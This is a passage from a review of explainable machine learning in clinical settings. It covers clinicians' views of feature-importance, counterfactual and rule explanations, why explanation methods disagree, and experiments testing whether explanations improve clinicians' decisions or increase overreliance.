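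The same clinicians thought that seeing similar past patients could help with a difficult diagnosis, but they did not find this appealing in intensive care or the emergency department, where time is short. They also questioned what "similar" would mean, since patients with the same outcome can have had very different courses, and outcomes can differ even among patients whose courses were similar.

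Some of the Toronto clinicians did want to see similar cases, because they were curious how other doctors had treated those patients and how the treatment had turned out. A list of cases chosen to explain a prediction is not designed to answer those questions about treatment.

For *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands for about half an hour each. The clinicians worked in fields including general practice, surgery, radiology and cancer care. They saw a simple example with three explanations: a bar chart of SHAP scores, a counterfactual, and a glass-box model made of short weighted rules.

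The clinicians tended to prefer the bar chart because they could take it in at a glance, but some distrusted its simplicity. One asked whether a complex decision could really be that simple, and another found it almost "not believable". Two of the ten said they already knew this kind of chart and might be biased towards it. Röber's team add that a simple explanation may encourage confirmation bias when it matches what the clinician already expects.

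Counterfactuals took longer to understand, but one clinician liked that they showed the effect of a change and called them "fluid". The clinicians also raised two objections that match known technical problems. One was that changing a feature alters the model's prediction but may not alter what happens to the patient. The other was that a counterfactual shows just one of endless other possible patients, with no clear reason to look at that one.

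The rules resembled how clinicians already make decisions, and seeing the mechanism made the predictions more believable. But two of ten thought a long set of rules would be too complicated to use on the spot.

Clinicians in both countries also asked for information that none of the three kinds of explanation is designed to give. They wanted to know how certain the model was about each prediction. Some in Toronto suggested that it should report a result only when it was very certain, because staff already face too many alarms. In the Dutch interviews, about half of the clinicians brought up the model's background without being asked, including what data it had learned from and how its developers had validated it. A doctor might find the invented patient's interval, from 32% to 81%, more useful than any of the scores.

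Rahman and colleagues interviewed 14 Australian clinicians. Six said the need for an explanation depends on how complex the patient's condition and the decision are. A nurse gave the example of pneumonia that staff might confuse with chronic lung disease. Two clinicians thought explanations mattered more for less experienced staff. Seven thought explanations help when staff are overloaded or prompt a safety check.

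Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasized technical characteristics and performance measures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use and act on the output within their existing work. This may explain why clinicians are tempted to read importance scores and counterfactuals as treatment advice.

All of these studies used small samples, recruited through personal networks or from people already interested in the subject. The interviews are useful for finding out what clinicians might object to, but not for estimating how many would.

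### A comparison using a real deterioration model

The most detailed comparison is a preprint from two US university health systems. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) surveyed 39 people who work in critical care or hospital medicine: 21 nurses, 17 physicians and one who did not state a role. Their neural network predicts whether a ward patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. They trained it on 284,302 hospital admissions, using 55 features measured over time. It resembles an early warning model that hospitals have already used.

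The participants saw three explanations of each prediction:

- **Feature importance**, from integrated gradients. The reference was the median of 100 randomly chosen training patients.
- **A counterfactual**, from CoMTE, the method that replaces whole series of measurements with those of another patient.
- **A rule**, from Anchors, a later method by the inventors of LIME. It lists conditions that are enough to keep the prediction where it is, almost regardless of the patient's other data.

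A rule for the invented patient would be "if the patient is over 75 and has a high respiratory rate, the alert fires". It holds whether the lactate is high or normal, because the risks, 58 and 52 respectively, are both high enough to trigger the alert. In one of the study's examples, the conditions were a lactate above 1.4, a respiratory rate above 20, a heart rate above 92 and extra oxygen, each at a stated time.

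The researchers made five high-risk cases by slightly altering real records, and a physician on the team checked that the cases were realistic. For each case, participants first looked at a table of the patient's data and ranked the five features they thought best indicated high risk. They then saw the three explanations in random order. After each one, they rated statements about it from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree) and could change their ranking.

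Brown and colleagues report these average results, along with the tone of the comments that participants wrote at the end:

| Measure | Feature importance | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It increased my trust in the prediction" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "It increased my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Features re-ranked after seeing it | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
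| Wholly positive comments | 15 of 24 | 4 of 23 | 5 of 25 |
| Wholly negative comments | 5 of 24 | 15 of 23 | 12 of 25 |

(The first three rows paraphrase the statements.) Feature importance came first on every measure. Its advantage in the first four rows was statistically significant after adjusting for the order of the explanations and for differences between participants. But the differences in the ratings are small. Feature importance led counterfactuals on trust by 0.17 points, on a scale where a full point separates "neutral" from "agree somewhat".

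When participants rated each type of explanation in general at the end of the survey, feature importance still had the highest averages. Its advantage was no longer significant for trust or either kind of understanding, and rules now scored almost as high on ease of understanding (0.82 against 0.85). The advantage was still significant for influence, which is how much participants felt an explanation had changed their view of which features mattered.

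Eighteen of the 39 participants (46%) wanted to see several types of explanation together. Of those 18, 15 included counterfactuals, 15 included feature importance, and seven wanted all three types. Counterfactuals drew the most negative comments, so clinicians may find them more acceptable as a supplement than alone. Most participants also wanted short explanations. Thirty of 39 preferred the top few features to a full list, and 32 of 38 preferred a short rule.

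Physicians' average rating of the importance of having explanations rose from 1.50 before the cases to 1.89 afterwards, while nurses' average was 1.0 both times. Brown's team suggest, but did not test, that the groups differed because physicians spend more time on diagnosis and treatment plans, where explanations can help, while nurses more often follow set protocols that an explanation is unlikely to change.

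### What the ratings measure

The ranking task may have favoured feature importance. Clinicians had to rank the five most important features, and a feature-importance display nearly provides that ranking. The display also showed an average of 5.6 features, compared with 3.8 for each of the other two explanations, partly because the researchers added any feature that appeared in those explanations. Clinicians therefore had more features to reconsider after seeing it. A task such as deciding whether one wrong measurement could have caused an alert might have favoured counterfactuals.

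People may also like an explanation without benefiting from it. Participants reported whether an explanation had increased their trust, but extra trust helps only if it goes to correct predictions and not to wrong ones. The study could not test this because the model had flagged all five patients as high-risk and the physician who checked the cases agreed, so there were no false alarms. The study also did not measure whether anyone made a better decision. People who say they understand a model may still be unable to predict what it will do with the next patient.

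A clinician could find a counterfactual easy to understand and still misuse it. In one of the study's examples, the counterfactual changed the prediction by lowering the patient's heart rate, respiratory rate and oxygen supply and raising the blood pressure, but turning down the oxygen of a patient who needs it would be dangerous.

A less obvious drawback was that the researchers standardized the importance scores. Participants could see that the oxygen supply at one point scored 4.5 standard deviations above the average, but not how many points of risk it added. Standardized scores also no longer add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the reference. The participants preferred simple displays, so they may not have missed this information.

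Brown and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They used one method for each type, with its default settings, so a low rating for counterfactuals may be due to CoMTE or to the way they drew its results. They tested only one model, and both health systems are academic. The analysis covers only the 39 people who finished the survey, out of 62 who started it. The survey took 48 minutes on average, so those who finished may have been more interested in explanations than their colleagues.

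### Comparisons that include past patients

Neither the study by Brown's team nor the earlier study they consider closest to their own included sample importance. The earlier study, published by Tjeerd Schoonderwoerd and colleagues in 2021, compared the same three types of explanation but used predictions and explanations that the researchers had written by hand. Other comparisons are narrower. One experiment, summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, compared counterfactuals with feature importance by having seven therapists and ten laypeople assess the movements of stroke survivors. *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* describes showing a decision tree, a table of probabilities and a counterfactual to perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during surgery.

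Rubegni, Ayoub and colleagues (2024), in *Designing for Complementarity*, came closest to putting all three kinds before clinicians. They built a prototype for diagnosing thyroid disease that never recommends a diagnosis. The clinician works through it as follows:

1. Examine the patient and choose a likely diagnosis: an overactive thyroid, an underactive thyroid or neither.
2. Enter that diagnosis and ask for up to ten similar cases with the same diagnosis, and up to ten counterexamples for each of the other two.
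3. Compare these cases with the patient, along with LIME scores that show which features support the chosen diagnosis.
4. Decide, or go back and try another diagnosis.

In one example, the patient had a TSH level of 0.1. TSH is a hormone that usually rises when the thyroid is underactive. The counterexamples for an underactive thyroid had TSH levels of 8.0 and 6.2, with only small changes to the other features. A doctor who suspected an underactive thyroid could see that this patient's TSH was far below the levels at which the model would predict one.

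An endocrinologist who tried the prototype liked it but wanted the feature scores to always appear rather than be optional. He thought three examples were enough when the thyroid seemed normal, but preferred more, perhaps five, when disease was possible. In earlier interviews, Rubegni and colleagues found that a radiology team was enthusiastic about counterexamples, because the clinicians already reasoned that way and often asked colleagues for a second opinion.

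However, the researchers generated this prototype's "similar cases" with DiCE, the counterfactual method, instead of taking them from past patients. They looked for slightly altered versions of the patient that kept the same diagnosis. These invented cases can't show a doctor whether the model's training data included anyone like this patient. Only two clinicians took part in the project, and the radiology team already shared the researchers' views about how AI should support decisions. The researchers did not measure which kind of explanation worked best.

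None of these studies had clinicians compare importance scores, real past patients and counterfactuals for the same predictions. The case against using past patients as explanations is therefore based mainly on the doubts of ten people in Toronto, who were thinking about emergencies. A pathologist or a clinic doctor with more time might find such explanations more useful.

### Doctors and patients

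Patients may prefer different explanations from their doctors. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report, describes a study that presented clinical scenarios to physicians and to people standing in for patients. According to the report, both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual reasoning. This evidence is weak because it comes from a news summary and measures satisfaction rather than understanding.

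None of the three kinds of explanation describes the cause or mechanism of a disease, so a hospital would still struggle to satisfy both groups. Patients may also be more likely than doctors to see a counterfactual as a treatment goal.

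## Why do explanations of the same prediction disagree?

Nearly half of the clinicians in the survey by Brown and colleagues wanted to see several types of explanation together. For the invented patient, age has the largest Shapley value, 22 of the 48 points, but the only single change that cancels the alert is to a normal respiratory rate. Both explanations are correct, but a doctor who saw them together might conclude that one is wrong.

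Explanations can disagree because they answer different questions, estimate feature importance differently, or describe different models. Only some of these disagreements indicate an error.

### Explaining the risk or explaining the alert

The Shapley values divide up the predicted risk, while the counterfactual concerns the alert, which depends only on whether the risk reaches 50. Shapley values can also be calculated for the alert, counted as 100 if it fires and 0 if it doesn't. Respiratory rate sets off the alert in four of the six orders, age in one and lactate in one, so their scores are 67, 17 and 17. Respiratory rate now ranks first, which agrees with the counterfactual.

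Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, argue that explaining a prediction and explaining the decision based on it are different tasks. In one of their examples, a system acts whenever a score reaches 1. The score depends on three yes/no features, here called P, Q and S:

score = P + Q + 10PS + 10QS

If all three features are present, the score is 22, and the Shapley values are 6 for P, 6 for Q and 10 for S. S has the largest value but can never affect the decision. If P or Q is present, the score is already at least 1, and if neither is present, S adds nothing.

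Computing Shapley values for the decision solves this particular problem, because S then gets zero. But the values still don't show which changes would reverse the decision. The researchers give three rules that produce identical Shapley values for a case with all three features:

| The system acts if the case has | Shapley values for P, Q and S | Smallest changes that reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|
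| P or Q | 50, 50, 0 | Remove both P and Q |
| P and Q | 50, 50, 0 | Remove either P or Q |
| All three, or P alone, or Q alone | 50, 50, 0 | Remove any one of the three |

A doctor who saw only the scores couldn't tell whether it would take one normal result or two to cancel an alert. Under the last rule, S scores zero because its positive and negative effects cancel out over the six orders, yet removing S reverses the decision.

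Fernández-Loría's team define a counterfactual explanation as a set of features that reverses the decision when all of them take default values, but not when only some do. The invented patient has two such sets, respiratory rate by itself and age together with lactate. A ranking of the three features can't show that either set is enough to reverse the decision.

They found the same problem in data on 71,938 loans, using a simulated lender that refused anyone whose predicted chance of default was above 23%. SHAP ranked the loan amount first for four refused applicants. One of them had six counterfactual explanations and another had 15, but the two shared only one. For one applicant, the researchers let only the loan amount and income vary. SHAP gave each a score of 50%, and changing either one would have secured the loan. If the limit had been 2.5 percentage points lower, the applicant would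 have had to change both, but the scores would still have been 50% each.

This argument is convincing for alerts and other yes/no decisions. But a doctor deciding how often to check a patient may care whether the risk is 58 or 90, and dividing the points among the features is more useful for that. Counterfactuals of this type also depend on the default values chosen for comparison. One applicant's loan was $16,122 above the average, but only $123 above the amount expected for approved applicants with similar records. Using the second comparison changed the reason for refusal from the loan amount to low income.

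### Similar patients who differ in the top feature

A list of similar past patients can also seem to contradict the feature scores. Suppose the invented patient is 76, and the software lists the ten past patients with the closest age, lactate and respiratory rate. All ten have high lactate and fast breathing, but six are between 72 and 75. A doctor looking for what they share would notice the lactate and the breathing, and might wonder why age has the highest feature score.

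The list compares the patient with close neighbours, among whom the age threshold makes little difference. The model gives the six younger patients a risk of 52 and the other four 58. The Shapley values compare the patient with someone who has none of the three features, and age accounts for much more of that larger gap. The doctor has no reason here to distrust either explanation.

### Necessary and sufficient features

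*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, a later paper from the team behind DiCE, relates the two kinds of explanation to necessity and sufficiency. A feature is necessary for a prediction to the extent that changing it alone alters the prediction. It is sufficient to the extent that the prediction stays the same when the other features change. The researchers argue that counterfactuals mainly identify necessary features, while LIME and SHAP tend to identify sufficient ones.

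For the invented patient, the respiratory rate is necessary for the alert. It isn't sufficient, because changing both age and lactate also cancels the alert. Age is neither necessary nor sufficient, even though it has the largest Shapley value for the risk.

DiCE can measure a feature's necessity and sufficiency in a larger model. The necessity score is the share of attempts that produce a valid counterfactual when DiCE may change only that feature. The sufficiency score is how much the share of successful attempts falls when DiCE must keep that feature fixed. On a credit dataset with 20 features, changing any one of the top three features from LIME or SHAP worked in fewer than half of the attempts, while changing the other 17 together nearly always worked. The comparison is uneven because 17 features offer far more ways to alter a prediction than one.

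The researchers also tested a neural network that predicts whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital. The network uses 222 features: 13 from triage, nine demographic details and 200 yes/no entries for the patient's complaints. For 200 test patients, they compared LIME's and SHAP's importance scores with scores based on how often DiCE changed each feature. On average, LIME ranked the complaints as most important, SHAP the demographic details and DiCE the triage features. The correlation between LIME's and SHAP's average scores was almost zero.

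An auditor's conclusions about fairness could depend on which ranking they saw. LIME ranks patients' complaints above details such as race and gender, while SHAP ranks them below.

LIME's ranking was also a poor guide to necessity. Changing its third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second. For about a quarter of the patients, the third-ranked feature was the urgency level the triage nurse had assigned, which DiCE often changed. None of the top three features from either method was sufficient, since DiCE found counterfactuals just as easily when it kept them fixed.

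SHAP gave many complaints scores near zero, while LIME's scores varied more. One possible reason, which the paper doesn't test, is that most patients have only a few of the 200 complaints. SHAP gives a score of zero to a complaint that both the patient and the reference lack, but LIME can still give its absence a nonzero score. These results don't establish that either method miscalculated.

### Measuring disagreement between importance scores

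LIME and SHAP are both supposed to show which features matter most, so users expect them to agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods to explain a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all of them compared the top features, their order and their signs, but ignored differences in the size of the scores because LIME and SHAP use different scales.

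The researchers turned these criteria into six measures. The table shows these measures for two sets of scores for the invented patient. The Shapley values are 22 for age, 16 for respiratory rate and 10 for lactate. When LIME gives more weight to close copies of the patient, its scores are 14.6, 15.8 and 9.8, in the same order.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top two features that appear on both lists | 1 |
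| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear on both lists with the same sign | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation over all three features | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 0.67 |

The two explanations agree completely by one measure and not at all by another. Measured agreement also depends on how many top features are compared. In one of their main tests, Krishna's team compared the top five of only seven features. Two random lists of five would share 71% of their features on average and could never share fewer than 60%, so a feature agreement of 0.7 would be no better than chance.

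"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared six methods of scoring feature importance on data about criminal defendants, credit applicants, news articles and photographs, but no patients. For a neural network that made predictions about defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations in multiple cases. For news articles, where each word is a feature, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. For photographs, agreement varied with the size of the features. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

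The methods disagree largely because they define importance differently. Random error from sampling probably explains little of the disagreement, because the researchers used enough samples for the scores to settle and computed exact Shapley values for the defendants. On the defendant data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. But plain gradients and integrated gradients strongly disagreed, as they do for the invented patient, where plain gradients give age 6 points and integrated gradients give it 22.

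Sarpong and Commey consider disagreement between methods informative only if the methods match in several respects, including how they fill in absent features and which reference they use. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output, such as the risk rather than its log-odds, and divide the data into the same features. If everything matches and the scores still differ, at least one set of scores is inaccurate, as can happen when two runs of KernelSHAP use too few samples.

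Most practitioners in a second study by Krishna's team did not check in this way. The researchers showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time when it was an option. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts at work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to settle them, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

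### Health records and pathology slides

Studies of clinical data have found everything from almost no agreement to a perfect match among the top features. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* reports that the highest rank correlation between any two of SHAP, LIME and permutation importance was 0.11. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the patients and measures how much accuracy the model loses, so there was little reason to expect it to match the others. But KernelSHAP and LIME both fit a weighted linear formula to altered copies of the patient, so the paper goes too far in saying there is no theoretical reason for SHAP and LIME to agree. A correlation this low would justify checking the settings of both methods.

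In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, SHAP and LIME shared between one and four of their top five features, depending on the type of model and the stage of disease. They shared an average of 4.0 for a random forest and 2.5 for logistic regression. Judging these figures requires knowing the total number of features, because two random lists of five drawn from 12 features would share about two by chance.

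*Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis* found that SHAP and LIME had the same top three features: the fraction of blood the heart pumps out with each beat, diabetes and age. This agreement doesn't prove the paper's conclusion that these are "indisputably the core predictors", because both methods may run the model on the same kinds of patients who couldn't exist, and so make the same mistake. Methods also agree more easily when a few features dominate. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026), which tested a language model that sorts medical abstracts by topic, found that explanations agreed more when the model was confident and the topic had a distinctive vocabulary.

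On pathology slides, the most plausible explanation may not be the most faithful one. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* compared heat maps for networks that detect cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. GradCAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, best matched the areas that pathologists had marked, while SHAP was the most faithful to the networks. According to a summary by Yesil Science, *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (2026), the best overlap with the pathologists' areas was 0.52, where 1 is a perfect match. When maps conflict, a pathologist who picks the one that looks right would tend to pick GradCAM++ and so give up some faithfulness. The comparison used one collection of images, so the methods might rank differently on others.

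### Equally accurate models with different explanations

So far, the explanations have described one model. Several equally accurate models may exist (model multiplicity), and on the ward where high lactate and a high respiratory rate always occurred together, such models gave different scores. The same can happen without correlated features. Suppose another developer gives the invented hospital a purely additive model:

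risk = 10 + 8A + 8L + 32R

The new model also predicts 58 for the patient and gives the same alerts as the original model in all eight rows of the risk table. But its Shapley values are 32 for respiratory rate and 8 each for age and lactate, so age, which ranked first in the original model, now ties for last.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models on 24 datasets. It found that models with equivalent predictions could still assign different importance to the same features, mainly because the models belonged to different families, such as linear models and decision trees. The paper also argues from theory that more data or better tuning would not remove the disagreement. In the hepatitis study, SHAP rankings also differed between logistic regression and tree-based models.

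Explanations that disagree can each be faithful to their own model. A statement such as "age matters most" therefore describes one model, not the patient's illness. If a hospital replaces its software, staff might see the same alerts with different reasons and could mistake this for a change in their patients.

When two models produce the same alerts, a hospital can sometimes tell which is better by comparing their predicted risks with what happened to patients. For patients whose only feature is age, the additive model predicts a risk of 18%, but 40% of them deteriorated. The original model is therefore the better guide to risk.

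The two models also have the same counterfactuals, because these depend only on which rows trigger the alert. Larger models with continuous features could have different counterfactuals even if they made the same predictions for every past patient, because their thresholds could fall at different points between those patients' values.

### Clinicians' reactions to conflicting explanations

Rahman and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to the 14 Australian intensive-care clinicians they interviewed. The software predicted that a patient's vital signs would soon trigger the hospital's early warning system, and two methods each listed three main factors behind the prediction. For one patient, one method's top factor matched the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, but none of the other method's factors did. For another patient, both methods identified the right vital sign but ranked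 it differently. The software's prediction was correct in both cases.

The conflicts mostly did not trouble the 14 clinicians, provided the alerts were accurate. They saw the software as adding to their own assessment of the patient, and three said that different explanations could lead to the same decision. However, three wanted to avoid ambiguous factors. One of these three said that disagreement between explanations was not an issue, but also that information out of context was "sufficient to make me less certain". Twelve clinicians linked their trust to how well the tool matched their own thinking.

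A hospital can reasonably use an accurate alert even when explanation methods disagree. A poor explanation may do little harm if staff will examine the patient regardless.

But staff at the bedside don't yet know whether the alert is accurate, so that condition is hard to apply. Even if the invented model's risks are right, 42 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 58% will not deteriorate. A doctor may use the explanation to decide whether to dismiss the alert. The interviews included no false alerts, so they don't show how conflicting explanations affect that decision when the alert is wrong. Staff may also use the listed factors to choose what to check first, so a list that omits the relevant vital sign could delay them.

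The clinicians' tolerance does not show that either explanation was faithful. In ordinary use they would probably see only one method's factors and would not know that another method disagreed. Rahman's team also note that they used a desktop prototype instead of a working ward system, and call for research on cases where the software's predictions conflict with clinicians' reasoning. A stronger test would mix true and false alerts, vary the explanation method at random, and record what staff did.

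### Averaging, and training for agreement

A simple response to disagreement is to average the explanations. This works for repeated runs of one method, because random errors tend to cancel out, but averaging different methods is harder to justify. The Shapley values for age, respiratory rate and lactate are 22, 16 and 10, and LIME's scores in its narrowest neighbourhood are 6, 12 and 6. The averages, 14, 14 and 8, add up to 36 points instead of the 48-point rise from the reference. Each average also mixes a comparison with the reference patient and a comparison with close copies of the real patient, so a doctor would have no clear way to interpret it.

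*Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), which studies the problem in models that summarize text, notes that averaging ranks or keeping only the top features usually fails to identify the cause of the disagreement. It describes a different approach, FD-trees, which deals with interactions between features in separate regions of the data. The risk table shows why this can help. For patients over 75, the model's formula reduces to

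risk = 40 + 6L + 12R

Lactate and respiratory rate no longer interact, so Shapley values, LIME and gradients all give lactate 6 points and respiratory rate 12. The methods agree because they now all compare this patient with others over 75. In a model with dozens of features, the software might need many small regions to make the methods agree.

Developers can also change the model so that explanation methods agree more. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between methods to the training objective, with an adjustable weight. The researchers take no position on whether such explanations are useful, and treat them as one check among several. The additive model above would meet the agreement part of the objective perfectly, since all the methods give it scores of 8, 8 and 32, but it badly underestimates the risk for patients whose only feature is age. Developers who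 train for agreement therefore have to check whether the predicted risks are still accurate.

### Feature scores from counterfactuals

The DiCE-based scores in the hospital study measure how often a feature changes across a set of counterfactuals. This makes the scores more relevant to the alert, but they depend on how many counterfactuals the software finds. Five rows of the risk table have no alert. Respiratory rate differs from the patient's value in four of them, and age and lactate each differ in three, so the scores are 80%, 60% and 60%. If the software keeps only the two counterfactuals that contain no unnecessary changes, all three features score 50%.

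*Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens, 2023) starts from a single counterfactual and divides the change in the prediction among the features that differ. Its CounterShapley method averages each feature's effect over every order in which those features could change. In the paper's example, a credit applicant's score would rise from 0.20 to 0.95 if she were 28 instead of 20 and earned $4,000 instead of $1,200. The method attributes 53.3% of the rise to salary and 46.7% to age.

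This amounts to computing Shapley values with the counterfactual as the reference. For the invented patient, changing respiratory rate to normal lowers the risk from 58 to 46, so respiratory rate gets all 12 points. The other counterfactual without unnecessary changes is a patient of 75 or under with normal lactate, whose risk is 22. With this reference, age and lactate get 18 points each, and respiratory rate gets none.

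The scores and the counterfactual no longer conflict, because both describe the same comparison. A display could show "compared with the same patient breathing normally, respiratory rate adds 12 points", which is clearer than a bar chart that doesn't name its reference. But someone still has to choose the counterfactual, and that choice determines whether the scores attribute all of the difference to respiratory rate or none of it.

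## Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

Naming the reference makes a bar chart easier to interpret, but a doctor can interpret the chart correctly and still make the same decision they would have made without it. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers need to compare clinicians who see a prediction and its explanation with clinicians who see only the prediction. They also need separate results for correct and incorrect predictions, because an explanation could make clinicians more willing to follow correct predictions and less able to reject incorrect ones.

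### Separating right advice from wrong advice

Suppose doctors at the invented hospital must decide which patients to move to intensive care, and the model's advice is right for 80% of them. These invented figures show how often the doctors might decide correctly:

| What the doctors see | When the model is right (%) | When the model is wrong (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 70 | 70 | 70 |
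| Prediction alone | 90 | 40 | 80 |
| Prediction with a persuasive explanation | 95 | 20 | 80 |
| Prediction with an explanation that exposes errors | 90 | 60 | 84 |

The persuasive explanation makes doctors agree with the model more often, whether or not the model is right. When the model is wrong, they follow it 80% of the time instead of 60%, so overreliance has increased. Overall accuracy hides the change because it stays at 80%. If p is the share of cases in which the model is right, then

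change in accuracy = p × (change when the model is right) + (1 − p) × (change when the model is wrong)

The persuasive explanation would change accuracy by 5p − 20(1 − p) points, where p is the proportion of cases the model gets right. The net effect is zero when p is 0.8. Accuracy would rise by 2.5 points with a model that was right 90% of the time and fall by 2.5 points with one that was right 70% of the time. An experiment that used only correct advice would show a gain of 5 points but would not measure the 20-point loss when the advice is wrong.

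Many experiments compare clinicians who see a prediction and its explanation with clinicians who see neither, and include no group that sees the prediction alone. In such an experiment, the persuasive explanation would appear to raise accuracy by 10 points, although the prediction alone raises it by the same amount.

### Heat maps beside a deliberately biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) made the full comparison in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a survey of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read short cases of patients admitted with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause.

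Two cases came without a model and gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. Six came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. They randomly assigned 226 participants to see image-based explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The table gives the change from baseline accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

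| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, explanations recovered only 2.3 of the lost points of accuracy, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful benefit. But even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were with no model.

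The researchers tried to make the bias easy to spot. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed the biased model relying on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team expected participants to notice this and disregard the predictions. The biased predictions mainly reduced specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed a condition the patient didn't have.

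The participants took a web survey and were younger than average for their professions. A clinician at the bedside can examine the patient and order another test, so the harm might be smaller there. But a busy clinician may spend less time on the heat map than a study participant would.

### Feature importance and drug doses

Decisions in intensive care often have no agreed right answer. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, therefore measured how much AI advice changed doctors' decisions. They gave each of 86 intensive-care doctors 16 cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each case, the doctor chose a rate of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

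For each case, the doctor saw one of four displays: the patient's data alone, the doses other doctors had chosen, a recommendation from a system called the AI Clinician, or the same recommendation with feature-importance scores. Every doctor saw all four displays, but for different patients. This table shows how far doses moved, on average, from those of doctors who saw only the patient's data:

| Added information | Change in fluid (ml per hour) | Change in vasopressor (mcg/kg/min) |
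|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with feature importance | 85 | 0.05 |

The recommendation influenced doctors, but adding the scores didn't increase its influence. Doctors took about 80 seconds per case whichever display they saw, so the scores don't seem to have made them think longer either. Several said the listed features didn't look physiologically plausible.

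The scores could still have been useful if they led doctors to accept good recommendations and reject poor ones without affecting the average change in dose. To detect that effect, the researchers would have needed to know which recommendations were good.

Doctors' opinions of the explanations were also a poor predictor of how much the explanations influenced them. On a scale from 1 to 5, trainees rated the scores' usefulness at 2.2 and senior doctors at 2.0, and those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained recommendations more closely. Nagendran and colleagues therefore question the use of self-reports to evaluate explanations. This concern applies to the many studies that measure only trust or satisfaction.

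How an explanation is presented may change how much it influences clinicians. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) compared a model's result shown alone, with SHAP scores, and with both SHAP scores and a written clinical explanation. Clinicians accepted the model's advice most when the written explanation was included. Average usability ratings rose from 60 out of 100 for the result alone to 69 with SHAP scores and 73 with the written explanation added.

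Researchers often measure acceptance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final decision − first decision) / (recommendation − first decision)

The weight a doctor gives a recommendation ranges from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it fully. A doctor who plans to give 100 ml of fluid per hour, sees a recommendation of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5. A higher weight improves care only if the recommendation is better than the doctor's own plan. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether greater acceptance of the written explanations means better decisions or more overreliance.

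### Unsafe recommendations in a simulated ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, by Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), tested doctors in a more realistic setting. Thirty-eight intensive-care physicians treated mannequins with simulated sepsis, while a researcher played the nurse. The physicians chose doses before and after seeing a recommendation on a screen. The researchers wrote all the recommendations. Each physician saw six, of which four were safe and two were clearly unsafe. An unsafe recommendation might be to sharply increase the vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

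Next to each recommendation, the screen showed four explanations:

- the five most important features
- the three most influential training examples
- the predicted effect of the dose on short-term mortality
- how much better the recommended dose scored than the alternatives

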